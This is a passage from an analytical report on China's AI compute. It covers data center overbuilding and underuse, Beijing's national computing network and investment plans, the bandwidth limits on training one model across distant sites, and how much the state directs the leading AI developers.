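Utilization varies widely around the national average. 郭 reports that data centers with Nvidia or Huawei Ascend chips are nearly full and have customers waiting for new capacity, while most with lesser-known brands are idle. Among centers with thousands of chips, the best run at 60 to 85 percent, but most state-owned and western ones run at 25 to 45 percent. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has said that almost no cards in the company's cloud servers are idle.

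Old data center space sat empty while new AI capacity ran short, partly because of how the industry grew. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, has mapped more than 1,000 Chinese data centers with over 24 gigawatts of capacity. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) explains that operators first built for many small customers, but AI companies later wanted whole buildings. ByteDance occupies about a fifth of all delivered capacity, nearly all of it rented, so landlords who cannot attract ByteDance or a few other large tenants have a much harder time filling their data centers.

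Local officials had reasons to build even without tenants. According to 赛格大道, their superiors judge them on investment, the number of racks and total computing speed, while the companies that might rent the machines care about price and how much work the chips can do. A new building raises investment figures at once, and the official may have moved on before anyone notices it is empty. In 2024 local governments and companies put out 458 tenders for AI data center projects. One county in Shandong planned a center costing 1.5 billion yuan. According to The Strategist, Shaanxi built 22 large data centers and three industrial parks, partly in the hope of becoming one of the program's hubs.

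Private investors took similar risks. Tom's Hardware reports that many builders assumed state companies and government agencies would rent the capacity, but demand fell short. Subsidies also attracted companies with little experience of running data centers. According to TechSpot, the monthly rent for a server with eight H100s fell from about 180,000 yuan to 75,000 by 2025, and some owners left their centers idle rather than run them at a loss. Established operators suffered too. Sinnet, a listed data center company, added a record 26,000 racks in 2025 but had filled only about 60 percent of its total, and it lost 759 million yuan.

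Many of the idle chips are also of little use to the companies that are short of compute. *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (Liang, 2026) attributes the underuse of older and mid-range capacity partly to incompatible software. A developer that has written its programs for Nvidia chips must adapt and retest them for each Chinese brand, and smaller brands offer few tools to help. Many of these chips are also scattered among small centers, so they can't work together as a training cluster, and lower rents wouldn't change that.

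Demand also changed while the centers were under construction. Data centers usually take two or three years to build, and many planned during the training boom opened after customers had turned toward inference. At a Shanghai conference in November 2026, data center executive Zheng Zheng described three mismatches: clusters are often the wrong size for the job, demand varies by hour, and places with cheap power lack customers. He added that an installed and rented chip may still do no useful work most of the time, according to Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* (2026). This may be why large clusters can be sold out even though 郭 puts the load on their servers at only 25 to 40 percent. If so, some of the most valuable idle time already belongs to paying customers, who might not want to give it up.

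Empty racks can be a result of the chip shortage. A Chinese company can build a 100-megawatt campus in Inner Mongolia within a year but cannot get enough accelerators to fill it, according to the University of Washington's *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026). 赛格大道 reports that a new facility for 100,000 Chinese chips in one western park had filled less than 20 percent of its racks. Idle chips suggest that customers don't want those chips at that price and place, while empty racks may mean that the owner could not buy enough chips. Counting both as "unused capacity" overstates how much compute China has.

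### What rising demand did to the idle centers in 2026

Demand for good chips rose sharply in 2026. Chips normally get cheaper as they age, but the monthly rent for a server of H100s, which date from 2022, rose 48 percent around Beijing, from 65,000 yuan in June to 96,000 in November, according to the investor news site CFi. That was still little more than half the peak rent of the first boom. Newer Nvidia hardware was scarcer. By November, a rack of B300 chips cost $2.8 million on the black market, according to *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026).

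Business improved at some western sites too. Builders at Zhongwei, in Ningxia, were working through the winter to meet a large increase in orders, according to CCTV, a state broadcaster with reason to choose favorable examples. In July, Securities Times reported that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators had run at full load in its first week. Xie Rendong of Tencent Financial Cloud told the Shanghai conference that compute rental had grown 62 percent in the first quarter from a year earlier and that demand was growing three times as fast as supply. Tencent sells cloud services and so has reason to describe demand as strong, but H100 rental prices also suggest that demand was outgrowing supply.

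National utilization figures were still low. In September 2026, 赛格大道 cited an estimate of about 30 percent from the server maker Inspur's research institute, close to the reports from 2025. Published averages often lag behind the market, and the 36.8 percent figure still quoted in October was for the previous year. New centers also open with empty racks, which can keep the average low even as older centers fill. Still, a general recovery should have raised the average by more than this. Most likely, demand filled the data centers that had good chips and capable operators and left many of the others idle.

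郭 cites an estimate that China would need about 2,577 exaflops of high-end AI compute in 2026. The official total supply for September was already slightly higher, yet rents for good chips kept rising. This would make sense if much of that supply consists of chips that customers in this market will not use.

Companies and governments kept building. From January to July 2026, the number and value of large data center contracts were both more than 18 percent higher than a year earlier, according to 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026). Local officials may have been ignoring the warnings about overbuilding, or companies with real customers may have been replacing them as the main builders. Everlyn and colleagues report that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter, more than twice as much as a year earlier, which suggests that the second explanation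 accounts for at least part of the growth.

### Overbuilding and Beijing's control over compute

The idle centers are evidence that Beijing does not direct China's compute as a single system. The central government published a plan for where to build, but provinces and counties built wherever they could find money. If it could not stop a county in Shandong from planning its own AI center, it would have more trouble persuading ByteDance and Alibaba to combine theirs.

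But overbuilding has also given Beijing a reason to tighten control. By mid-2025, Tom's Hardware reports, the NDRC was reviewing the whole sector. It banned small computing projects funded by local authorities and began to check other proposals for signs of real demand, such as purchase contracts. Over 18 months, governments and companies scrapped more than 100 projects, compared with 11 in 2023. Beijing has also said that data centers should reach at least 60 percent utilization and that cities whose centers run below 50 percent should not add large new ones, according to The Strategist. These thresholds probably refer to racks, since thresholds based on chip load would rule out new construction in much of the country.

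The review has had limited success. More than 350 AI data centers seem to have opened between late 2024 and June 2026, but the number under construction or in planning stayed near 400, so new proposals must have replaced the finished and canceled projects about as quickly as they left the list. Some of the new proposals may be for the large, well-planned centers that the NDRC wants, but the review did not stop provinces and companies from starting new projects.

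The chip controls also probably did not cause the tightening. Low utilization was already a problem in 2021, and when the NDRC launched the hubs in 2022, it argued that gathering data centers there would let it coordinate resources better. Xi's 2025 complaint about duplication also covered electric vehicles, an industry that did not depend on restricted AI chips. The shortage makes each wasted chip a greater loss, which may have made officials stricter, but they would probably have intervened anyway.

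The review mainly restrains counties, provinces and inexperienced investors, whose centers have the emptiest racks and the least wanted chips. The leading developers are using their chips, so the argument about waste gives Beijing little reason to take them. Stricter rules may strengthen these developers and the large cloud companies, because they can show customers and purchase contracts that a county government cannot. The hubs concentrate more of China's compute in fewer places, which would help the government if it later wanted to seize it. For now, though, the NDRC is using its powers to decide who may build new data centers, and the companies using the centers still choose which models to train.

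## What the national computing network pools, and whether it could train a leading model

Restricting new construction does not put idle chips to use. Beijing's national computing network is meant to do that, and Harithas cites it as evidence that China is already centralizing its compute. So far, the network mostly pools information about computers across the country. Whether it could also combine their power to train a leading model depends on the links between them, software and chips, as well as on policy.

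### From a 2023 plan to one of six national networks

In October 2023, MIIT and five other agencies, including the central bank and the education ministry, proposed an "Internet of computing power" through which China's data centers would work together. MIIT's *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023) called for a common way to identify machines and verify users, and for scheduling platforms that could send jobs between regions and between different kinds of chips. It also set targets for the links, including that signals between the data center zones in the national hubs take no more than 1.5 times the theoretical minimum time.

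Much of this was exploratory. The agencies planned to "explore" building the scheduling platforms and to test connections on platforms run by the ministry and the provinces. Two years later, the ministry was still looking for technical solutions and invited companies to take on challenges in computing infrastructure to strengthen the network (MIIT 2025). The 2023 plan treats the eight hubs of East Data West Computing as the network's nodes, so part of the design is older than the chip controls.

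In April 2026, China's leaders raised the network's political rank by making it one of six national infrastructure networks. The other five are for water, electricity, communications, freight and underground urban pipes (CGTN, 2026). In May, the NDRC promised implementation plans for all six. CGTN reported that the plans aimed to expand investment and stabilize growth while supporting industry, public services and national security.

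China's government put computing in the same program as sewers and reservoirs, so it is probably thinking about construction spending as much as AI. The timing also doesn't fit well with a response to the chip controls, because the April decision came three months after Washington loosened its rules on the H200.

Officials have also said that companies should do much of the work. In June, NDRC spokesperson Li Chao said that market forces would play a decisive role in building the network, with the commission coordinating and giving guidance, according to China Daily's *China to accelerate construction of computing power network* (2026). Chinese officials often praise markets while steering them closely, so the statement is weak evidence about how much control Beijing wants, but it suggests that the project isn't meant to take over the companies' chips.

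### What the computing supermarket sells

By September 2026, Beijing had approved 17 regional nodes for connecting computing facilities and was linking platforms across all 31 of mainland China's provincial-level regions. The network's marketplace had more than 10,000 business users and over 200 suppliers offering more than 2,000 computing products, according to China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026). The marketplace also gave access to more than 300 large AI models.

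The 10,000 users are businesses with registered accounts on what officials call a "computing supermarket", according to Economic Information Daily's *全国一体化算力监测落地 算力网建设提速* (2026). A business with an account may not have bought anything, and a product could be anything from a few hours on a small server to a long lease on a large one. The number of chip-hours sold would be a better measure of how much compute the marketplace moves between owners.

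The network is intended mostly for small customers. CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, described computing supermarkets and "computing banks" as ways to make AI affordable for small and medium-sized companies, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). A place to compare prices helps a parts maker that needs a few chips for a week much more than it helps ByteDance, which rents whole buildings.

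State media describe similarly modest uses for the connected data centers. A center in Lichuan, Hubei province, handles tourism, government services and satellite data, according to Xinhua's *China's integrated computing network spurs new industrial opportunities* (2026). A satellite company put a ground station next door so that it could process its data there. CCTV reported on systems in Inner Mongolia that recognize individual cows by their faces and a model that helps farmers trade fodder. It also described data centers that train self-driving models, but this takes much less computing than training a leading language model. Many of these customers probably deal with a data center directly, so the examples show how the infrastructure is used but provide little evidence about sales through the marketplace.

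A related system, the national supercomputing internet, connects more than 30 computing centers with about 200,000 accelerators, according to CCTV's *又一万亿级投资周期开启！* (2026). More than 60,000 of them are Chinese chips at a site in Zhengzhou that opened in April. Besides listing machines, the system takes a user's description of a job in ordinary language, divides the job into tasks, and finds suitable machines. CCTV reports that queuing jobs and moving them between centers raised use of the system from less than 50 percent to full load. If that is accurate, active scheduling can fill machines that would sit idle under a simple list of offers, at least when customers are willing to wait.

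But the system is small compared with the country's total. If its accelerators are as fast as the average in China, 200,000 of them equal about 76,000 H100s, or 3 percent of the official national total for September. The 60,000 in Zhengzhou equal about 23,000.

### What "pooled" means

Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state research institute in Shenzhen that also trains its own models. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, he described three stages of building the network, according to China Daily's *National computing grid to become 'public utility'* (2026). He said the work of pooling the country's computing resources was about 70 percent complete, meaning that roughly 70 percent of those resources were in a single database that updates in real time.

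The chips in Gao's database are pooled only in the sense that they are registered. The database records who owns them but doesn't bring them together in one place, and each owner still decides which jobs its chips run and what to charge.

| Stage, as Gao describes it | Timing | Who decides what the chips do | Degree of centralization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity listed in a live database | About 70% complete in July 2026 | Each owner | Second: a shared register |
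| Tasks coordinated within companies or between cooperating firms | Over the next five years | The owners who take part | Second, for selected participants |
| Tasks move between providers without users knowing where they run | One or two decades | A scheduling system, under rules still to be written | Second; third if the state sets the priorities |

The coordination planned for the next five years will not serve the public at first. Some of it will take place within single companies, and a company hands nothing over to the state by moving work between its own data centers. Two companies that share work will presumably do so under a contract that either can end.

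Seamless sharing could lead to more state control. CCTV compares the network to a national power grid, where dispatchers decide which power stations run. Someone who could move every computing job in China could also decide whose job goes first. If a ministry used that power to favor certain developers, it would be allocating scarce compute, which is the third degree. But Gao estimates that the technology is ten or twenty years away. Harithas expects a leading model to need millions of chips by 2030, so a planner who wanted to compete at that scale could not wait for the technology.

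Official claims about the network's coverage differ. Two months after Gao gave his figure of 70 percent, People's Daily's *超六成算力纳入监测，一体化算力网如何建？* (2026) put the monitored share of computing power at over 60 percent in its headline. That same week, MIIT announced it had achieved coordinated monitoring nationwide. All three claims could be true if "nationwide" means that every province takes part, and if a machine can be in the database without sending live data. The claims could also rest on different ways of counting ordinary processors.

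If Gao's share applies to AI chips, the database covered about 1,530 exaflops, equivalent to some 1.5 million H100s, out of the June total of 2,185. The chips outside the database may include some that a national project would want most, such as smuggled Nvidia hardware, which is better suited to training than most Chinese chips.

Scheduling is less advanced than monitoring. Yicai's *三部门：优化算力资源供给* (2026) reports that in late November 2026, MIIT, the NDRC and the internet regulator issued a plan for the communications network that includes building a unified national platform to monitor and schedule compute. Since this is still listed as a task, officials probably cannot yet send work to every data center in the country.

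The register could still make later centralization easier, because a ministry that wanted to ration chips or take them over would first need to know who had them, how fast they were and how busy they were. But the ministry would also need authority over the owners, which the register does not provide.

### The draft 2 trillion yuan plan

Bloomberg's *China preparing US$295 bil plan to fund nationwide AI buildout* reported on 9 June 2026 that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a more ambitious plan, to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centers over five years. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of the data centers, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80 percent of the technology, including AI chips. The government would connect the country's scattered facilities into one network by 2028. Most of the money would come from government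 bonds and state investment funds. Bloomberg's unnamed sources said the discussions were at an early stage and details could change.

This plan would give the state much more than a register, since state companies would own or operate large numbers of new chips. How centralized it would be depends on who could use them. If the telecom companies rented the chips to anyone who paid, the plan would add a large state supplier to the market. If they reserved the chips for a few developers, it would reach the fourth degree of centralization. Bloomberg describes the goal as spreading AI through services such as health care, transport and city management, which suggests many users. Bloomberg also reports that nobody has made clear how the network would work alongside the data centers of private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, whose spending is not included in the 2 trillion yuan.

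Trivium China's *China's USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan of investment over five years in January 2025, when they published guidelines for data infrastructure. That is roughly $60 billion a year, far less than the $760 billion that the largest American cloud companies together expect to spend in 2026.

Even so, the plan could take a large share of China's chips. If half of the money went on accelerators, at the $40,000 per H100-equivalent used earlier for ByteDance, it would buy about 740,000 H100-equivalents a year. If 80 percent of those were Chinese, the state telecom companies would need about 590,000 a year from domestic suppliers, or between half and four fifths of Huawei's likely 2026 output. Private developers would have to compete with them for chips until production grew. James (2026), in *China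 drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*, warns that limited chip output could delay the 2028 target.

Several other figures for the same period are easy to confuse with this one. At a press conference on 31 July, an NDRC spokesperson said that computing networks would attract 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, mainly from enterprises, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). Liu's *“十五五”算力网建设将新增直接投资4万亿元* (2026), a report on the same press conference, attributes the estimate to unnamed outside institutions. "Enterprises" can include the state telecom companies, so most of the money may not be private.

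| Amount | What it covers | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion yuan | Data centers in the draft plan, over five years | Government bonds and state funds |
| At least 5 trillion yuan | The draft plan with the power grid included | Not given |
| 3.8 trillion yuan | MIIT's plan for information infrastructure to the end of 2030 | Not given |
| 4 trillion yuan | New direct investment in computing networks, 2026–2030 | Enterprises |
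| 25 trillion yuan | All six national networks, over five years | Under discussion in August 2026 |

The draft does not appear to have been adopted by early December. At the July press conference, the NDRC said it was still drawing up a separate plan for each of the six networks. In August it set up a group with grid operators, telecom companies and computing suppliers to coordinate the work, and it was still devising ways to fund the work, according to Caixin's *China's Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). In November, the National Data Administration launched a plan for the digital economy that again promised to build the computing network faster, Yicai reported. Beijing clearly intends to spend heavily on the network, but it has not publicly committed to the 2 trillion yuan version.

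### What two training sites have to exchange

Even if Beijing had the authority to use every chip in the database, it would still have to get distant data centers to train the same model together.

The simplest way to train one model across two sites is to give each site a complete copy of the model and half of the training data for each step. The chips at each site calculate how the model's parameters, its internal numbers, should change, and combine their results. The two sites then exchange and average these results and apply the same update to both copies, so that the copies stay identical.

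A leading model can have a trillion parameters. If each change takes up two bytes, one full set is 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits. Each site has to send that much to the other at every step. With a link of *B* terabits per second in each direction, the exchange takes 16/*B* seconds. If the calculation for each step takes *c* seconds and the chips wait during the exchange, the two sites together reach an efficiency of

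*E* = *c* / (*c* + 16/*B*)

compared with the same chips in one place, where we can ignore the time for this exchange. The table assumes that *c* is 10 seconds.

| Link between the sites | Time to exchange 2 terabytes | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 400 gigabits per second | 40 seconds | 20% |
| 10 terabits per second | 1.6 seconds | 86% |
| 80 terabits per second | 0.2 seconds | 98% |

At 400 gigabits per second, two sites would work more slowly than one alone, because they would spend four fifths of the time waiting. At 10 terabits per second, they would do about 1.7 times the work of one site. Engineers can reduce the waiting by sending the results for some parts of the model while the chips are still calculating others. With perfect overlap, the 10-terabit link would add no time, but the 400-gigabit link would still leave the chips working only 25 percent of the time. Storing each change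 in one byte would halve the exchange time, with some loss of precision.

A 10-terabit link is feasible. An optical fiber carries many wavelengths of light at once, and 25 wavelengths at 400 gigabits each would be enough. But the operator would have to reserve that capacity for one customer for months. China is also laying better cable. CCTV reports that a new line along a high-speed railway through the Qinling mountains has 16 times the capacity of the previous generation.

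Official descriptions of the network tend to emphasize delay, which matters much less than capacity for this kind of training. China has built more than 70 transmission channels between its hubs and other key regions, and CCTV says signals can now travel between the eight hubs within about 20 milliseconds. Adding 20 milliseconds to a 10-second training step would lengthen it by 0.2 percent.

Adding sites makes the task harder. In a common arrangement, the sites pass results around a ring, and each of *k* sites sends 2(*k* − 1)/*k* times the full set of changes. Each site sends 2 terabytes if there are two sites and 3.6 terabytes if there are ten, which would take 72 seconds at 400 gigabits per second. Every site also has to wait for the slowest link. A center with 1,000 chips has to send as much as one with 100,000, although it does only a hundredth of the work. Most of the small centers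 in the database would therefore delay training more than their chips would speed it up.

### Synchronizing less often

Distant sites can avoid most of this traffic by exchanging results less often. Each site trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 100 steps before the sites merge their changes. DiLoCo, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, is a well-known method of this kind.

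If the sites synchronize every *H* steps, the waiting time per step falls to 16/(*B* × *H*) seconds. With a 400-gigabit link and *H* at 100, it drops from 40 seconds to 0.4 and efficiency rises from 20 to 96 percent, so an ordinary leased line could replace a very expensive one.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges because each one learns from different data, and some of what they learn conflicts when the sites merge them. The merged model may then need more training to become as good as one trained on chips that stayed synchronized. If it needed 20 percent more, the effective efficiency would fall from 96 percent to 80 percent. Good results on small models don't establish how large this penalty would be for a trillion-parameter model on 100,000 chips.

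Even when sites exchange data less often, the chips within each site still have to share a model too large for any one of them and trade data many times during each step. So the method can join a few large clusters, but it can't make a large cluster out of a thousand small server rooms.

### Why mixed chips are a further obstacle

The national network contains Nvidia, Huawei and many lesser-known chips. This mix is manageable for separate jobs, because a scheduler can send each one to a center whose chips can run it. Splitting one training run between different kinds of chips is much harder.

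Differences in speed between sites are the easier problem. If one site is twice as fast as another and both receive the same amount of work, the faster site sits idle half the time, and the pair delivers only two thirds of its combined speed. The developer can fix this by giving the faster site twice as much data, as long as the speeds stay predictable.

Software causes more trouble, because Nvidia's and Huawei's chips use different programs to calculate and exchange results, so engineers have to write and maintain two versions of the training code. The versions can also round numbers differently. Small differences may do no harm, but when a run goes wrong, engineers have to work out whether the model, the link or one of the chip types caused it. A site whose software crashes often can also delay every other site waiting for its results.

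Chinese companies are still working on these problems. In September 2026 China Mobile's general manager, Chen Yangfan, named connecting different kinds of chips and scheduling across regions as research priorities for the company. Synchronizing less often also helps, because differences between sites matter less when they rarely exchange results. A rushed project would probably use one kind of chip throughout and leave out much of the national stock.

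### What China's trials have achieved

China's best-documented trials of training across sites come from China Telecom. In one, the company trained a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of OpenAI's GPT-3, on 1,024 processors connected by 120 kilometers of installed fiber. Training was more than 95 percent as efficient as at a single site, according to MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training*. In another, described in Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Successfully Completes the Pilot Commercial Deployment of Large Language Model*, it trained a 177-billion-parameter model using 1,024 processors and a 500-kilometer optical loop between Beijing and Tianjin. The two sites are less than 100 kilometers apart, so the loop let engineers test a greater distance.

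The 120-kilometer trial combined two ways of dividing the work. Some groups of chips trained copies of the model on different data, as in the two-site example. The engineers also split the model into consecutive parts, so that one group of chips passed its intermediate results to the next. Splitting the model can reduce traffic between sites because the intermediate results may take up less space than a full set of changes, but a group has to wait whenever the one before it is late.

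Researchers at China Telecom and Huawei have continued this work, arguing in *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* that large models need more than a single data center can provide. The November plan from the three agencies promotes related technology, including a way for one machine to write directly into the memory of another far away. This saves time when chips exchange large amounts of data, but it works poorly on links that lose data. Chinese engineers therefore put much effort into "lossless" long-distance networks.

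The results are impressive engineering, but 1,024 processors are about 1 percent of a leading cluster. Suppose the 120-kilometer trial lost exactly 5 percent of its time to the link. With 100 times as many chips and the same total work per step, the calculation would take a hundredth of the time but the exchange would take as long as before, so efficiency would fall from 95 percent to about 16 percent. Developers give larger clusters more work per step, which helps, and they can buy faster links. MEA Tech Watch says that connecting data centers with 10,000 to 100,000 processors takes from 100 to more than 1,000 terabits per second. That is far more than the 10 terabits in the earlier example, which assumed that only one combined set of changes crosses the link.

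### The claim of 98 percent efficiency

The Future Network Test Facility is a fiber network of about 55,000 kilometers that links 40 Chinese cities. Gizmodo reports that its director, Liu Yunjie, told the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily that the network connects distant computing centers and achieves 98 percent of a single center's efficiency. He called it revolutionary for uses such as training large models. Gizmodo describes the facility as a giant pool of computing power and the centerpiece of East Data West Computing.

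In its account of the facility's official approval, the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025), of which Liu is a member, describes something more limited, a large test infrastructure where researchers can try out new kinds of networks. The facility's main demonstration was moving 72 terabytes of data about 1,000 kilometers from a radio telescope in Guizhou. Tom's Hardware reports that the early demonstrations concentrated on moving large amounts of data and controlling traffic precisely.

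Moving telescope data is a useful test of a network, but training puts a different load on it. Two sites training a trillion-parameter model in sync would transfer 72 terabytes in only 36 exchanges. A long training run has many thousands of steps, and the chips sit idle whenever an exchange is late.

The 98 percent figure could well be correct for some training job. If each step takes 10 seconds, two sites reach it when each exchange takes no more than 0.2 seconds. A model with 10 billion parameters produces 20 gigabytes of changes per step, which an 800-gigabit-per-second link can carry in that time. A trillion-parameter model would need a link 100 times as fast. The figure is no evidence that the facility could train a leading model unless we also know the size of the model, the number of chips and the speed of the link. It also comes from the project's own director, and the telescope transfer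 doesn't test it.

### The network beside one very large cluster

On paper, the computing power in Gao's database exceeds that of the American data center Colossus 2. For training, the comparison looks very different.

| | H100-equivalents, approximate | Could it train one leading model? |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity listed in Gao's database | 1.5 million | Not as a whole: many owners, sites and kinds of chips |
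| National supercomputing internet | 76,000 | Not as a whole: more than 30 centers |
| Its Zhengzhou site | 23,000 | Possibly a smaller one, if fast links join all the chips |
| Horinger and Ulanqab together | 200,000 | Possibly, with a dedicated link and the owners' consent |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | Yes: one owner and one campus |

The pair in Inner Mongolia is the most promising Chinese combination in the table. Huawei's campus at Horinger and the large data center at Ulanqab are a little over 100 kilometers apart, close to the distance in China Telecom's first trial. Together they have less than a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei owns the chips at Horinger, ByteDance may own those at Ulanqab, and the two sites may use different chips. To combine them, the government would need an agreement or an order, a reserved fiber link and a team of engineers, none of which the database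 or the marketplace provides.

If Beijing wanted one very large training cluster, sending new chips to a single site would be easier than linking old ones across the country. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' fictional scenario, the government does this at Tianwan. A real attempt might not change the number of users or nodes on the national network.

The network could still help Chinese developers train better models by taking over their other work. A company could rent scattered chips to serve its users and keep its own best-connected chips for training. The idle time that CAICT counted in 2025 amounted to about 100,000 H100-equivalents. If developers could use all of it for work now done on large clusters, they would free roughly as much compute for training as Horinger has. In practice the gain would be smaller, because many idle chips are slow or hard to program. Each company would also keep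 its own freed chips, so this use of the network would help several competing developers without bringing them any closer to a merger.

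## What Beijing wants from AI and how far it controls the leading developers

Linking Huawei's data center at Horinger to the one at Ulanqab, or sending a year's new chips to a single site, would take an order from Beijing. China's leaders would give it only if they wanted a frontier model more than the services those chips now provide. They would also need enough power over the companies to enforce the order, and people who could run the project.

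### How much Beijing wants general AI

Matthew Johnson argues in the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that AGI is a top priority of the party's increasingly centralized technology planning. He traces the ambition through eight years of documents. The State Council, China's cabinet, listed theory for general AI among the research goals of its 2017 AI plan. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the party's top two dozen officials, that scientists should work in unexplored parts of the field. In 2023 Beijing's city government adopted measures that included pooling compute from several clouds and looking for new routes to AGI. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model, Xi urged the Politburo to gain the advantage in AI. That August the State Council issued its "AI+" plan, with goals for 2027, 2030 and 2035.

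Much of this evidence depends on translation. The Chinese term that Johnson renders as AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, which would cover any capable chatbot. He acknowledges that Xi did not use the term in 2018. He also cites a June 2025 industry ministry meeting, which dealt with "general large models" and how to use them in factories, and an AGI competition in Inner Mongolia, which was for applications and drew more than 120 companies. The "AI+" plan is mostly about using AI in science, industry, consumption and government.

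Johanna Costigan, who writes about Chinese technology policy, instead reads the 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 as putting adoption first and mentioning general AI only modestly. The party's October 2025 proposals for the Plan also emphasized use, calling for China to seize the "commanding heights" of AI's industrial applications. The Plan commits the government only to "explore" building "ultra-large" computing clusters. Chinese planners choose such verbs with care, and "explore" is one of the weakest. MIIT also used it for its scheduling platforms, which are still unfinished.

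Johnson would answer that frontier research and adoption support each other, so a plan that emphasizes adoption doesn't show indifference to AGI. That may be true of money and political attention, but the two compete for chips. An accelerator serving a hospital can't train a model at the same time. If adoption used half of the compute in China, a single project could use about 1.3 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.6 million. A shortage forces leaders to choose between the two aims, and the Plan's priorities suggest they would protect adoption unless something alarmed them.

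The Chinese government might not want a single project, even if it is as ambitious as Johnson describes. He writes that under what the party calls the "new national system," the state builds computing centers, funds research and sets standards, while companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn breakthroughs into products. He also quotes the official account of Xi's April 2025 remarks, in which Xi called for an innovation system "led by enterprises."

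### Control tends to follow confidence

*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that China's leaders give AI companies more freedom and use technology to drive growth when they feel that China is behind, then reassert control when they feel strong.

| Period | How Beijing saw China's position | Policy toward AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Heavy investment, little regulation |
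| 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States in important areas | Investigations, fines and rules for algorithms |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT, and facing the chip controls | Softer rules and more support |
| From early 2025 | Confident after DeepSeek's R1, but with a weak economy | Pulled in both directions |

Beijing eased its planned AI rules in 2023, just when it had most reason to fear a chip shortage, which fits poorly with the claim that scarcity leads to centralization. The chip controls arrived in October 2022 and ChatGPT a month later. Singer and Sheehan note that the controls then looked like a possible threat to the survival of Chinese AI, because nobody knew that stockpiles and Nvidia's modified chips would soften their effect. In April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, drafted rules that would have made developers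 guarantee the truth and accuracy of their training data and their models' answers, which no developer could have done. Scholars and companies objected, and the final rules in July were much milder.

However, a government can relax its rules about what chatbots may write while tightening its control over chips. *China’s AI development model in an era of technological deglobalization*, a report from the German China-research institute MERICS, covers some of the same period and finds that officials responded to export controls partly by organizing scarce computing resources more tightly, under a policy that predated the controls. Singer and Sheehan's pattern rests on only four periods, and the economy and the pandemic also changed between them.

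Beijing's actions from 2020 to 2022 are good evidence of its power over large companies. Regulators stopped the stock listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. They also wrecked a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. A government that accepted those losses could probably make ByteDance give up some of its chips. But those measures restrained companies, and officials did not have to do the companies' work afterward. A national AI project would need the companies' engineers to cooperate for years.

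### The science commission and the state laboratories

The party's Central Science and Technology Commission is best placed to order a merger of the leading developers. The 2023 reorganization that Harithas describes created the commission, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads it. A merger would involve the NDRC, MIIT and the internet regulator, which each have their own programs to protect. As a party commission, it ranks above all three and can settle disputes between them.

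The commission makes it easier for Beijing to order a single project, but it doesn't determine how centralized China's AI development is. It has no large data centers of its own and trains no models. It could as easily tell ministries to support ten developers as to merge them.

State laboratories do train models. Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018. With Huawei, it leads a network of computing centers that is part of the national network. According to MERICS, the laboratory's machines helped Huawei develop its PanGu language models. This is a small-scale example of the fourth degree of centralization, in which the state supplies the compute and a chosen company builds a model on it. The laboratory has also built its own model, PengCheng Mind, using Huawei's software.

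Other state institutes are trying routes to AGI that may need fewer chips. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020 with backing from the city and two ministries, wants to build agents that learn from small amounts of data by acting in a real or simulated world. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how this approach and a second one came together in Wuhan.

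In May 2021 the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a general AI platform for Wuhan's industry. Its main model, Zidong Taichu, handles text, images and other kinds of data. A Peking University institute founded in Wuhan in 2022 added a "social simulator," which models how people in a city behave and is meant to help officials govern it. The developers hope that exposure to a whole city's factories and daily life will make the AI more general, so that it can run the city better and learn more as it does. Hannas and colleagues think the project could matter far more than DeepSeek's early work.

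The Wuhan center that hosts Zidong Taichu had a modest 400 petaflops of computing power in September 2024. If that figure is for 16-bit precision, it equals about 400 H100s, or 1/200 of Huawei's present capacity at Horinger. Officials expected all of Wuhan's computing centers together to reach 30 exaflops in 2025, which on the same assumption is at most about 30,000 H100-equivalents.

The models are smaller too. Zidong Taichu's third version had a claimed 100 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026. DeepSeek's V3, released at the end of 2024, is a fairer comparison. It had 671 billion parameters but used only 37 billion for each token. Parameter count is a rough guide to ability, but other evidence also favors the private companies. The thirteen competitive developers that Gul names are all companies, and Moonshot's model ranked third in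 the world on independent tests in July.

A state laboratory could therefore host a national project but probably couldn't lead one without engineers from the private developers. If the Wuhan approach worked, Beijing might not need a giant cluster. The chip controls can't explain why the state chose that approach, because the Wuhan project began 17 months before the controls.

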